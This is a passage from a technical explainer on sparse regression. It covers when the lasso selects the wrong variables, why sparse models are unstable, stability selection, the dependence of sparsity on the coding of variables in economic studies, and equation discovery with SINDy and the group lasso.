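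If the totals stay below 1 by some fixed margin, the lasso selects the true model with a probability that approaches 1, provided λ shrinks at a suitable rate. If the condition fails, this probability doesn't approach 1 for any choice of λ, even if someone who knows the true model picks λ after seeing the data.

Zhao and Yu give an example with three variables. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are independent of each other, and the third overlaps with both:

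x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

Here e is independent noise, and all three variables have variance one. The outcome depends only on x₁ and x₂. If their true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total for x₃ is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the condition fails. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, x₃ entered the lasso's model first and never left. If the coefficients are −2 and 3, the total is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, so the condition holds, and the lasso drops x₃ with a suitable λ.

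The lasso includes x₃ because it can partly replace x₁ and x₂ at a smaller penalty. Giving x₃ a coefficient of 0.3 supplies 0.2 of x₁ and 0.2 of x₂, plus a little noise. The lasso then penalizes 0.3 units of coefficient instead of the 0.4 that x₁ and x₂ would need to contribute the same amount. With an unlimited sample and a threshold of 0.1, the lasso's coefficients for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. When the true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, x₃ improves the fit for one variable but worsens it for the other, so including it doesn't reduce the penalty. The lasso's coefficients are then −1.9, 2.9 and 0.

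Choosing a sparser model doesn't help in the first case. When the threshold is between 2.33 and 3.33, x₃ is the only variable left. An analyst who raised λ until one variable remained would report the one that has no effect. Forward stepwise selection also wrongly adds x₃ first, because its covariance with the outcome is 3.33, compared with 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

Zhao and Yu tested how demanding the condition is by generating 1,000 random correlation tables for each combination of the number of variables and the share that were relevant. The percentages show how often the condition held.

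| Number of variables | One-eighth relevant | One-quarter relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

These figures show that the condition is much easier to meet when the true model is very sparse. They don't estimate how often the lasso fails in practice, because real correlations aren't random. Another simulation, with 32 variables, five of them relevant, confirmed that the condition matters at ordinary sample sizes. With 100 observations and little noise, some value of λ nearly always gave the right variables and signs when the condition held by a comfortable margin, but almost none did when it failed badly.

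Some correlation patterns guarantee that the condition holds. With q relevant variables, it holds whenever every correlation between predictors is below 1/(2q − 1) by some margin. This limit is 0.2 for three relevant variables and about 0.11 for five, and few observational data sets stay below it. The condition also holds when correlations shrink by a constant factor with each step along an ordered list of variables, such as 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 at two steps and 0.125 at three. Zhao and Yu note that Tibshirani and others used this pattern in their simulations. Good results in those simulations may therefore make the lasso look more reliable than it would be on other data.

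An analyst can measure the correlations between predictors but can't check the condition without knowing which variables are relevant and the signs of their effects, which is what the lasso was supposed to estimate. Outside knowledge can sometimes provide this information, for example if a doctor is confident about the direction of each effect, but an analyst can't confirm from the data alone that the lasso has chosen correctly.

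Zhao and Yu trace the failure to the lasso shrinking the true coefficients too heavily, which leaves irrelevant variables to make up the difference. As λ falls towards zero, the coefficients in the failing example approach 2, 3 and 0, so with plenty of data an analyst can use a light penalty and then discard the small coefficients. Another option is to use the lasso to make a long shortlist and run best-subset selection on it. Penalties such as SCAD and MCP, which shrink large coefficients less, are closer to a fixed penalty per variable, but their objectives can have several local minima, so they are harder to minimise. All of these methods can correct the over-shrinkage, but they can do little when a sample is too small to distinguish a relevant variable from one that closely resembles it.

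### Why one observation can change the model

Near-duplicates also make a sparse model sensitive to small changes in the data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved this for a demanding definition of stability. They measured how much a model's error on a new case can change when we remove one observation and refit the model, taking the largest change across all data sets and all possible new cases. For ridge regression, this change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but for the lasso it doesn't shrink.

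The proof uses duplicated predictors. For example, two thermometers, A and B, might agree on every day but one, with an outcome that is about twice their shared reading. On the remaining day, A reads 0, B reads 10, and the outcome is 0. A model that uses only A, with a coefficient of about 2, fits every day, including this one. Any weight on B would add error on that day without reducing the penalty, so the lasso uses only A.

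Without the unusual day, the two thermometers have identical readings, so using A alone, B alone or any mixture of the two gives the same error and the same penalty. If the procedure returns the model that uses only B, that model predicts 20 for the unusual day instead of 0. A fixed rule such as "always take A" wouldn't help in general, because it would fail if the thermometers' readings were swapped. A million more ordinary days wouldn't help either, because A and B would be tied on all of them. Even if B were a slightly better predictor on the ordinary days, including one sufficiently unusual day could still determine which thermometer the procedure chooses.

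Ridge regression splits the weight between A and B, because two coefficients of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than coefficients of 2 and 0. With many ordinary days and a light penalty, its prediction for the unusual day is stable but wrong, at about 10 whether or not that day is in the data.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), by the same researchers, showed more generally that a procedure that produces sparse models cannot be stable in this sense. This is because a sparse procedure has to be able to drop a redundant copy, such as one of the thermometers, and a tiny change in the data can then determine which copy it drops.

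A sparse model can still be stable. The theorem is about the worst possible data set, and if no two predictors are close substitutes, the lasso may select the same variables every time. The theorem also concerns changes in prediction error, not in the list of variables. If thermometers A and B agree on every future day, replacing one with the other won't affect any prediction, but it will change which one appears to matter.

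The lasso is robust in a different way, as Xu and colleagues prove in their 2008 paper. Suppose each predictor's column of data may contain errors up to a certain overall size, and we want the coefficients that do best under the worst such errors. A form of the lasso gives those coefficients. It essentially sets a variable's coefficient to zero if some permitted error in its column would make the variable useless. So the lasso protects against bounded measurement noise but remains sensitive to which observations are in the sample.

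Zhou and colleagues found this sensitivity in LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions of models too complex to read. LIME makes copies of a case with small random changes, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a short linear model to the results, often choosing its variables with the lasso. The researchers explained one prediction of a breast-cancer classifier 100 times, each time generating 1,000 new copies and listing five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The classifier and the case stayed the same, so the differences between the lists came entirely from the random changes in the copies.

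Their remedy is to test, each time a variable is about to enter, whether its lead over the runner-up would probably survive a new set of copies. If the lead isn't significant, the program makes more copies and starts again. For example, if 1,000 copies give a p-value of 0.20 and the target is 0.05, the program needs about 3,800 copies. If two features matter equally, even more copies may not settle their order, so the program needs a limit on how many it makes. The remedy works because LIME can create as much data as it needs, whereas a researcher with 60 patients usually can't generate thousands more.

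### Selecting variables by how often they appear

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, make use of the variation between samples. Their procedure can be wrapped around the lasso, forward selection or many other methods. With the lasso, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half for a range of values of λ, and record which variables it selects at each value. Set the range so that it selects about q variables in total.
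3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves.
4. For each variable and each λ, calculate the share of halves in which the lasso selected the variable. Take the variable's highest share over all values of λ.
5. Keep the variables whose share is at least π, a threshold usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The expected number of irrelevant variables that get through has an upper limit:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

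With p = 500 variables, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the limit is 400/(0.8 × 500) = 1.

If the lasso picks 20 of 500 variables and does no worse than guessing, an irrelevant variable has at most a 4% chance of being selected in a given half of the data, and at most a 0.16% chance of being selected in both of two halves that share no observations. A variable selected in at least 90% of random halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs. The chance that an irrelevant variable does this is at most 0.16%/0.8 = 0.2%, so the expected number of irrelevant variables selected is at most 0.2% of 500, or one. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 60% would raise this limit to four.

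The calculation also assumes that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, meaning the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Real data seldom guarantee this. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on two real sets of predictors with simulated outcomes, where the assumption probably didn't hold. The method made far fewer false selections than a lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation, which uses prediction error on held-out parts of the data, and it found nearly as many relevant variables.

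They also used data on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with the activity of 4,088 genes as predictors and vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They left six genes associated with the outcome unchanged and shuffled the rest between samples, which removed any real connection between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, the top four were unshuffled.

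Stability selection therefore helps with choosing λ and with removing variables selected by a fluke in one sample. But it can't remove an error that the lasso makes in every sample. In Zhao and Yu's failing example, the lasso will select x₃ in practically every half-sample when the full sample is large, so x₃ will pass any threshold. The limit on false selections doesn't prevent this, because x₃ overlaps with the relevant variables and isn't interchangeable with ordinary noise.

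For this problem, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the randomised lasso, which raises the penalty on a random selection of variables in each run. Suppose each of the three variables has a 50% chance of a penalty five times as high. With a light overall penalty and plenty of data, x₃ enters only if its own penalty is less than two-thirds of the sum of the other two. This is always true when x₃ has the ordinary penalty, but when x₃ has the higher one, it is true only if x₁ and x₂ both have it too. So x₃ appears in 62.5% of runs, while x₁ and x₂ appear in nearly all of them, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them. In the vitamin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above the others.

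Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this method can find the true variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof assumes that no small group of predictors is too close to redundant, and the method may miss variables with small coefficients. It can also do badly with strongly correlated data. Nouraie and colleagues tried drawing new random penalties for every subsample, as the original method specifies, but the results were so poor that they used one fixed random draw in their comparisons.

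Stability selection can miss relevant variables that are near-duplicates, because they can split the selections between them and all fall below the threshold, as in the case analysed by Faletto and Bien. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the possibility of counting how often the lasso selects *at least one* member of a group of related variables. This can show that the group matters, but not which member is responsible, and somebody has to define the group. Penalties that select whole groups also depend on how the groups are defined.

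### Breaking ties with a ranking

Nouraie and colleagues' Stable Lasso tries to settle the choice between correlated variables in advance. It first ranks all the predictors with a method called Air-HOLP, which takes their correlations into account instead of judging each one separately. It then multiplies the lasso penalty for the variable ranked r by

1 − 1/r

The top-ranked variable therefore has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, the tenth has 90% of it, and the hundredth has 99%. If two variables are close substitutes, the higher-ranked one has a smaller penalty, so the lasso tends to select it every time. The computation is otherwise an ordinary lasso.

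The researchers tested this on 100 simulated data sets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 variables. The variables formed five groups of 200, with correlations from 0.8 to 0.99 within a group, and only one variable in each group was relevant. The researchers measured stability on a scale where 1 means every subsample gives the same selection and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The Stable Lasso had a median stability of 0.75, and the ordinary lasso had the lowest median of the methods in the main comparison. The Stable Lasso was also the most accurate of those methods at identifying the relevant variables, and it remained so when the correlations were reduced to between 0.4 and 0.8.

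The most stable method in the comparison, a version of the adaptive lasso, had very poor accuracy. It sets its penalties using coefficients from an initial lasso fit. If that fit favours the wrong member of a group, the penalties help to select the same wrong member in every subsample. A high stability score therefore can't show by itself that the method selected the right variables.

The same caution applies to the Stable Lasso's results on real data. Nouraie and colleagues used measurements from 60 mice to search 22,575 candidate genes for those associated with an enzyme. The ordinary lasso reached a stability of at most 0.054, while the Stable Lasso reached 0.85. However, the researchers calculated the ranking once from all 60 mice and used it in every subsample. They acknowledge that fixed, unequal penalties generally raise stability even if the penalties favour irrelevant variables.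 Much of the improvement could come from reusing the ranking, and the score doesn't show whether another 60 mice would produce a similar ranking.

The Stable Lasso selected two genes, one in every subsample and the other in 88% of them. A gene with no penalty would be selected in almost every subsample, so a frequency of 100% is weak evidence for whichever gene ranked first. Earlier studies using different methods had each reported one of the two genes, which is more encouraging. But those studies aren't an independent check if they analysed the same mice, and only a new experiment could show whether the genes affect the enzyme.

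In later simulations, a penalty multiplier that approaches 1 more slowly, 1 − 1/√r, was slightly more accurate. Adding the ranking-based weights to SCAD and MCP made both more stable and more accurate. But these improvements all depend on the quality of the ranking. If the ranking puts an irrelevant variable above the relevant one it resembles, the weights will consistently favour the wrong variable.

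The Independently Interpretable Lasso deals with the correlations more directly, by adding a penalty for selecting correlated variables together. In Nouraie and colleagues' simulations, it was about as accurate as the Stable Lasso but less stable. It was also much slower, taking just over 72 hours on 25 data sets even with several processors working in parallel. The penalty discourages selecting both thermometers, but it doesn't determine which one to keep.

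*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* replaces the original predictors with uncorrelated ones before selecting any. In the simulations, the method was slightly more stable than the Stable Lasso and had comparable accuracy. But the new predictors are generally combinations of the original variables, so a model with only two of them may still involve many genes.

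## Why a model can be sparse in one set of variables and dense in another

Replacing a model's variables, such as genes, with combinations of them can change how many nonzero coefficients the model has, even if its predictions stay the same. Other changes of basis can do this too, and the same model can have one nonzero coefficient in one basis and a thousand in another.

### A tone, a click and an age effect

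Suppose a microphone records a pure tone as 1,024 samples, and the sound wave completes exactly five cycles in that time. Two of the samples fall where the wave crosses zero, and the other 1,022 are nonzero. But we can also write the recording as a weighted sum of 1,024 sines and cosines of different frequencies, and then only one of the weights is nonzero.

A click, by contrast, is sparse in samples and dense in waves. If the recording is silent except for sample 301, it has one nonzero sample. Building it takes 1,023 of the 1,024 waves, because they have to add up at that sample and cancel at all the others.

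A recording of the tone and the click together is dense in both bases, but it needs only two coefficients if we combine the samples and waves into one oversized list. Researchers use lists like this to describe the internal activity of neural networks. The drawback of such a list is that it allows many possible descriptions of the same recording. With our list of samples and waves, a description that uses 11 or fewer entries is certain to be the sparsest, but a longer one may not be.

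The same thing happens with ordinary survey variables. Suppose a dataset covers people aged 20 to 79, and an outcome is 2 points higher for everyone aged 50 or over. A researcher might give each year of age an indicator variable, which is 1 for people of that age and 0 for everyone else. One age must serve as the reference, and each coefficient measures the difference from it. If the reference is 20, the coefficients for ages 50 to 79 are all 2, so 30 coefficients are nonzero. If the reference is 65, the coefficients for ages 20 to 49 are all −2, so 30 are again nonzero.

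The researcher could instead use the indicators "21 or over", "22 or over" and so on up to "79 or over". Only "50 or over" would have a nonzero coefficient. Both lists contain 59 indicators and can express the same age effects, so least squares makes the same predictions with either. The lasso doesn't, because it penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 60 for the first list and 2 for the second if the indicators aren't rescaled.

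Thresholds aren't always the better choice. An effect that exists only at age 65 needs one coefficient with yearly indicators but two with thresholds, one for the rise at 65 and one for the drop at 66. If the outcome rises steadily by 0.1 a year, all 59 coefficients are nonzero with either set of variables, but one coefficient on age itself is enough.

### Choosing the basis after seeing the answer

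*Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) considers an outcome that depends only on the first principal component of the predictors, the weighted sum of them that varies the most. The model has one nonzero coefficient if its variables are the principal components, but it is dense in the original predictors because the first component combines all of them.

They also point out that any model can be made sparse by constructing a suitable basis afterwards. The least-squares model of PSA, for example, has eight nonzero coefficients. If we define a "PSA score" as the weighted sum of the eight measures in that model, the model has one predictor with a coefficient of 1. But a doctor still needs all eight coefficients to calculate the score, so the model is no easier to understand.

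Giannone and colleagues conclude that asking whether a model is sparse is meaningful only if the basis is chosen beforehand, without using the outcome or the predictors' values in the sample. They use the original variables in their study of six economic data sets, partly because people are most tempted to interpret a model economically when it has a few untransformed predictors.

This rule excludes the PSA score, but it doesn't determine which basis to use. A researcher could choose yearly indicators, thresholds or age itself before seeing any data, and all three would satisfy the rule.

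### Three studies with their controls rewritten

Economists often want to estimate a single coefficient, the effect of a treatment such as a policy. They add control variables to account for other differences between the people or places they compare. When there are hundreds of controls, many researchers use post-double-selection, which runs one lasso to find controls that predict the outcome and another to find controls that predict the treatment. It then fits ordinary least squares with the treatment and every control that either lasso selected. The method assumes that a few controls can account for nearly all the confounding.

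Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, repeated three published analyses that selected controls in this general way. They changed only how they wrote the controls, in ways that don't affect ordinary least squares when all the controls are included.

How sparse a model is can depend on which redundant column we drop, such as the indicator for a reference category. Suppose the average outcomes in four regions are 5, 5, 5 and 9. If the first region is the reference, the coefficients for the others are 0, 0 and 4. If the fourth is the reference, they are −4, −4 and −4.

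Centring can also change how sparse a model is. It means subtracting a constant from a variable before squaring it or multiplying it by another variable. An outcome equal to (x − 3)² needs one coefficient if the researcher subtracts 3 before squaring. Without centring, the same curve is x² − 6x + 9, which needs two coefficients and a constant.

The first analysis was Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen's 2014 study of abortion and crime in 48 American states. Its table of controls had 303 columns, nine of them redundant, and there were about 3 trillion ways to choose which nine to drop. The second was Ferrara's 2022 study of whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the South. It selected controls by statistical significance instead of with the lasso. The third was Enke's 2020 study of how voters' moral values relate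 to their support for Donald Trump.

The table shows the estimates from Kolesár and colleagues' replications, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the width of the range divided by the standard error of the replicated sparse estimate.

| Outcome | Least squares, all controls | Sparse estimate | Range when dropping other columns | Width in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 | 1.0 |
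| Property crime | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 | 1.8 |
| Murder | 2.240 (2.819) | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 | 1.1 |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 | 2.5 |
| Trump vote compared with earlier Republicans | −3.676 (1.416) | −1.921 (0.941) | −2.120 to −1.840 | 0.3 |
| Trump vote, 2016 election | −12.399 (1.357) | −12.335 (1.050) | −12.357 to −11.955 | 0.4 |
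| Trump vote, primaries | −5.318 (2.660) | −7.778 (1.544) | −8.618 to −7.716 | 0.6 |

Kolesár and colleagues' own figures are somewhat higher for the first two studies, at 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors for the crime outcomes and over three for Black workers' jobs. Switching between common ways of centring the controls moved the estimates in those two studies by up to 1.3 standard errors. When the researchers let each control's centring constant vary by up to one standard deviation either way, the estimates moved by more than 1.7 standard errors for every outcome. The estimated effect of abortion on violent crime then ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, so a choice most readers would never notice could change its sign.

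These ranges show the extremes over many possible choices, so two researchers who chose differently would usually disagree by less. The voting study's results were also fairly stable when only the reference categories changed. But a standard error is supposed to measure an estimate's uncertainty, and these leave out a source that can be just as large.

Least squares avoids the problem, but its estimate for violent crime has such a large standard error that it is compatible with almost any effect. The sparse estimate's standard error is 85% smaller. Kolesár and colleagues calculate that, with p controls, n observations and fairly uniform errors, sparsity can legitimately reduce the standard error to about √(1 − p/n) of its least-squares value at best. For 294 controls and 576 observations, that is 0.70, a reduction of 30%. The rest of the apparent gain probably comes from variation in abortion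 rates that the full set of controls was supposed to remove and the selected controls leave in.

When there are a fifth as many controls as observations, the reduction is at most about 11%. Kolesár and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of controls is close to or exceeds the number of observations.

They also surveyed the 50 most-cited empirical papers that cite these sparse methods, and found that 47 used them. Of those, 76% didn't specify the basis in the text, so a reader couldn't tell exactly how the researchers had written their controls. Questions about redundant columns or centring arose in 81% of the papers. Only one paper had more controls than observations, which makes least squares impossible and some assumption like sparsity necessary.

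### How rarely a random basis is sparse

Researchers who use their software's default basis might happen to get one in which the model is sparse. Kolesár and colleagues calculated the chance of this by taking a model with a single nonzero coefficient and choosing a new basis at random.

The most extreme version applies a random rotation to the variables. With two variables, the coefficients 1 and 0 become cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the angle of rotation. These are nearly sparse only if θ is close to a multiple of 90°. If "close" means within 5°, about one rotation in nine qualifies. With three variables, only about one in 88 does, because the vector of coefficients must lie within 5° of one of three axes.

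A random rotation of p variables makes their coefficients behave like p independent normal draws, scaled to keep their sum of squares fixed. Normal draws rarely include a few values much larger than the rest. Among 50 draws, the largest two account for only about a fifth of the sum of squares on average. The sparse methods need much more concentration than this, because their guarantees require the number of important controls to be well below √p/log p, which is 1.8 for 50 controls and 4.6 for 1,000.

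Kolesár and colleagues prove that, with p variables, the log-probability of an adequately sparse result is of the order −(p/4) log p. For 50 variables, this gives a probability of 50^(−12.5), or less than one in 10²¹. The theorem describes what happens as p grows, so this figure only indicates the scale of the probability.

The result for random rotations is a benchmark, since nobody picks a rotation at random. A more common choice, that of a reference category, is much more likely to give a sparse model. If 57 of 60 categories have the same effect, a reference category chosen at random has a 95% chance of being one of those 57, in which case the model has only three nonzero coefficients.

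But the age effect has a different level in each half of the age range, so no choice of reference age makes it sparse. The researcher needs an indicator for the right *group* of ages. Kolesár and colleagues also considered indicators for random groups of categories, where each category has a fixed chance q of belonging to each group. The probability of a sparse result is then at most about (1 − q)^K, where K is the number of categories outside the group that matters. In the age example, K is 30, so if q is one-half, the bound is about one in a billion, although this theorem too is exact only as the number of categories grows large.

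Their result for polynomials looks less severe at first. They assume the outcome depends on a single high-degree polynomial of z + λ, where z is normally distributed and λ is a shift between 0 and 1 standard deviations. A researcher who doesn't know about the shift uses polynomials of z. The probability that the model remains sparse goes to zero, but its upper bound falls slowly, only slightly faster than 1/log p.

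However, when sparsity fails here, it fails badly. For example, their formula shows that a shift of half a standard deviation turns a single coefficient of 1, on a Hermite polynomial of degree 50 scaled to have variance one, into eight coefficients of at least 1, the largest about 7.

Kolesár and colleagues use this example to question the usual reason for combining polynomials with sparse selection. If the true relationship is smooth, a few low-degree terms approximate it well whatever the shift, and the researcher can include them all without selection. Selecting from a long list of terms is useful only if the relationship needs some of the high-degree ones. In that case the relationship isn't smooth, and a small change in the basis can change the coefficients substantially, so the researcher needs a good reason for using that particular basis.

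### Methods that don't depend on the coding

One response is to use a method that gives the same answer however the researcher codes the variables. Several such methods exist for categorical variables. All-pairs methods penalize the difference between the effects of each pair of categories, so they need no reference category. Other methods keep or drop all the indicators for a variable together.

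The methods that merge categories assume that the categories fall into a few types, with nearly equal effects within each type. Kolesár and colleagues consider this a strong assumption for professions. It may be more plausible that a few underlying skills affect the outcome and that their effects add up. If a profession either requires or doesn't require each of five skills, there are 32 possible combinations, which could all have different effects. An all-pairs penalty would then have no two professions with the same effect to merge, even though five coefficients describe all the effects.

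A penalty that stays the same under every rotation can't favor sparse solutions. Rotating the coefficients doesn't change ridge regression's penalty, for example, so the method doesn't favor solutions that lie along the axes, where some coefficients are zero.

Researchers could also estimate the centring constant from the data, or try every reasonable basis and report a range wide enough to cover all the results. The second approach is impractical with 3 trillion versions, and it is valid only if at least one of them is sparse. That may not be true, since Kolesár and colleagues' tests often rejected sparsity in their three applications whichever version they tried.

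Choosing a basis is different from choosing how heavily to penalize coefficients. In a large enough sample, a wide range of penalties gives valid results if the model is sparse in the chosen basis, but no amount of data will make the results valid in a basis where the model isn't sparse. Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of basis from knowledge of the subject, which takes away much of the appeal of a method that was supposed to be automatic.

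The choice of basis matters less for prediction than for interpretation, as Kolesár and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wants accurate predictions can compare several bases on held-out data, and the average error may hardly differ between them. But when two bases predict equally well, a reader can't use this comparison to decide which set of coefficients to interpret.

### Short laws in the right coordinates

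Physicists and astronomers have often found a good basis through knowledge of their subject. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) mentions two examples. Planetary motion became much simpler to describe once astronomers measured it from the sun, and Fourier's waves turned the equation for heat flow into a separate equation for each wave.

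Equation discovery tries to find such laws automatically. The best-known method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), from Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*. It works as follows:

1. Record the variables that describe a system at many moments, and measure or calculate their rates of change.
2. Make a library of candidate terms, such as x, y, xy and x².
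3. Use least squares to write each rate of change as a weighted sum of the terms.
4. Set every coefficient below a threshold to zero, refit the others, and repeat until the set of nonzero terms stops changing.

Brunton and colleagues tested it on simulated data from the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

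The equations have seven terms when multiplied out. The library included products and powers of x, y and z up to the fifth degree, so there were more than 150 possible coefficients. SINDy found the correct seven terms and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03%.

The simulation supplied the data in the variables that make the law short. If the instruments had recorded s = x + y and d = x − y instead of x and y, the same law would have 11 terms:

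ds/dt = 13.5s + 4.5d − 0.5sz − 0.5dz

dd/dt = −13.5s − 24.5d + 0.5sz + 0.5dz

dz/dt = 0.25s² − 0.25d² − (8/3)z

A rotation that mixes all three variables generally produces 24 terms. The library still contains every term needed, but the result no longer looks like a simple law. More complicated changes of variable can produce terms that aren't in the library. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states that SINDy can identify the equations if researchers have measured the right variables and the library is rich enough to express the law.

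A larger library of candidate terms can make the right model harder to find, because some terms may be nearly identical on the available data. For one system of three linear equations, SINDy found the right model when the library stopped at second- or third-degree terms. Adding fourth- and fifth-degree terms caused problems because combinations of them could approximate the simple terms.

Brunton and colleagues' most instructive example is a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. They simulated the flow on a grid with 292,500 values and reduced it to three coordinates. Two of them, x and y, describe the oscillation, and z describes a shift in the average flow. In a standard model of this flow, the equation for x is

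dx/dt = μx − ωy + Axz

where μ, ω and A are constants. Its last term is quadratic, a product of two coordinates. Once the rhythm has settled, z stays close to x² + y², and the same term becomes Ax(x² + y²), which is cubic. So one law is quadratic in three coordinates and cubic in two. Specialists had debated for about 15 years how the flow could follow a cubic law when the basic equations of fluid motion have only quadratic terms.

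SINDy found a quadratic model like this one when the data included flows still settling into the regular rhythm. Without those flows, it found the cubic model, which fits the settled rhythm but doesn't describe how the flow gets there. Both models are sparse, and only data from outside the regular rhythm could show which was more general.

### Learning the coordinates as well

Champion and colleagues tried to find the coordinates and the law together. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them, while fitting a SINDy model to those numbers. The training penalized errors in the reconstruction and in the predicted rates of change. It also penalized the sum of the absolute values of the SINDy coefficients, which favored coordinates in which the law has few terms.

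In one test, Champion and colleagues used a Lorenz system to generate 128 measurements, each a mixture of x, y, z and their cubes. The method found three coordinates and a law with seven terms. This law differed from the Lorenz equations, but a further change of variables gave it the same sparsity pattern and nearly the same coefficients, apart from scale. The researchers knew which equations to look for, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar system would have a seven-term law and no indication that a more recognisable version existed.

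In another test, the input was a simulated video of a swinging pendulum, whose angle z follows the equation d²z/dt² = −sin z. Five of ten training runs found this equation. The other five used the same data and method but produced a different result.

A short law in learned coordinates is weaker evidence than a short law in variables that a scientist chose beforehand. According to a standard theorem about smooth systems, near any state that isn't at rest there are coordinates in which one variable grows at a constant rate and the others don't change. That law is almost as sparse as a law can be, and complicated systems have one as well as simple systems. Champion and colleagues require more of their coordinates, which have to work across whole trajectories and let the network reconstruct the measurements. They also tested the Lorenz model on 100 new starting points, where its errors were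 very small. These checks support the model better than the fact that it has only seven terms.

The method needs almost noise-free data, because noise makes rates of change hard to estimate. Later versions include *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) and *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026). The 2026 version is designed for noisy measurements but keeps SINDy's central assumption that the law is sparse in a suitable library.

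Learned coordinates also move some of the complexity out of the equation and into the network that calculates them, much as the PSA score hides eight coefficients. Champion and colleagues warn that this network may not work on data far from its training data, even if the equation does. Rowan and Doostan criticize a similar study for calling its equations interpretable without explaining what the learned variables meant.

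## Building the structure of the data into the pattern of zeros

Researchers can also keep the original variables and use what they know about the data to choose a penalty that makes the zeros fall in certain arrangements, such as whole groups or runs of neighbouring positions. Statisticians call this structured sparsity. It can help a lot, but only if the arrangement favoured by the penalty resembles the one in the data.

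### Keeping or dropping whole groups

Biologists sort genes into pathways, which are sets of genes that take part in the same process. If a pathway affects a disease, several of its genes probably do, so it makes sense to keep or drop them together. The group lasso does this by minimising

average squared error + λ × (√k₁ ‖β₁‖ + … + √kₘ ‖βₘ‖)

Here βⱼ is the list of coefficients in group j, kⱼ is the number of variables in the group, and ‖βⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in βⱼ. The factor √kⱼ is needed because noise alone tends to make ‖βⱼ‖ larger for larger groups.

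If all of a group's coefficients are zero, moving one of them to a small value ε adds ε to the length, just as in the lasso. But if another coefficient in the group is already 1, the length rises only from 1 to about 1 + ε²/2. So once one variable is in the model, the rest of its group can enter with small coefficients and barely increase the length.

Suppose two pathways have four genes each, the predictors are uncorrelated, and least squares gives the coefficients in the table. The lasso applies a threshold of 1 to each coefficient, and the group lasso applies a threshold of 1.5 to the length of each group's coefficient vector.

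| Pathway | Least squares | Lasso | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| B | 1.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Pathway A has a length of 1.8, so the group lasso keeps it, although none of its genes would pass the lasso's threshold. Pathway B has a length of only 1.2. The group lasso keeps all four genes in pathway A, so a reader learns that the pathway matters but not which of its genes do. Adding the ordinary lasso penalty to the group penalty allows individual genes to drop out of a pathway that stays in the model.

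The group lasso also suits categorical variables, since it can keep or drop all the indicators for "region" together. However, the version above still depends on the reference category. In the earlier example of four regions with average outcomes of 5, 5, 5 and 9, the coefficients were either 0, 0 and 4, which have a length of 4, or −4, −4 and −4, which have a length of 6.9. *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) treats the measure of a group's size as an important choice in defining the method. One option is to measure how much the group's contribution to the predictions varies across the data. If the regions are equally large, that contribution has a standard deviation of 1.7 with either reference category.

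### Overlapping groups and interactions

Many genes belong to more than one pathway, and the group lasso penalizes these genes once for each pathway. Suppose pathway 1 contains genes A and B, pathway 2 contains B and C, and only pathway 1 affects the disease. If the penalty adds up the lengths of the two groups' coefficient vectors, dropping pathway 2 sets B and C to zero and leaves only A.

The latent group lasso avoids this by giving gene B a separate coefficient in each pathway and adding the two together:

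β = v₁ + v₂, with the penalty λ × (‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖)

The list v₁ is zero for genes outside pathway 1, and v₂ is zero for genes outside pathway 2. Dropping v₂ now leaves both A and B in the model. A reader sees a set of complete pathways, as long as the pathways are the right units.

The behaviour that causes trouble with pathways is useful for interactions. Suppose a model contains x₁, x₂ and their product, and the researcher wants to keep the product only if both variables are also in the model by themselves. A suitable penalty is

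λ × (‖(β₁, β₁₂)‖ + ‖(β₂, β₁₂)‖ + |β₁₂|)

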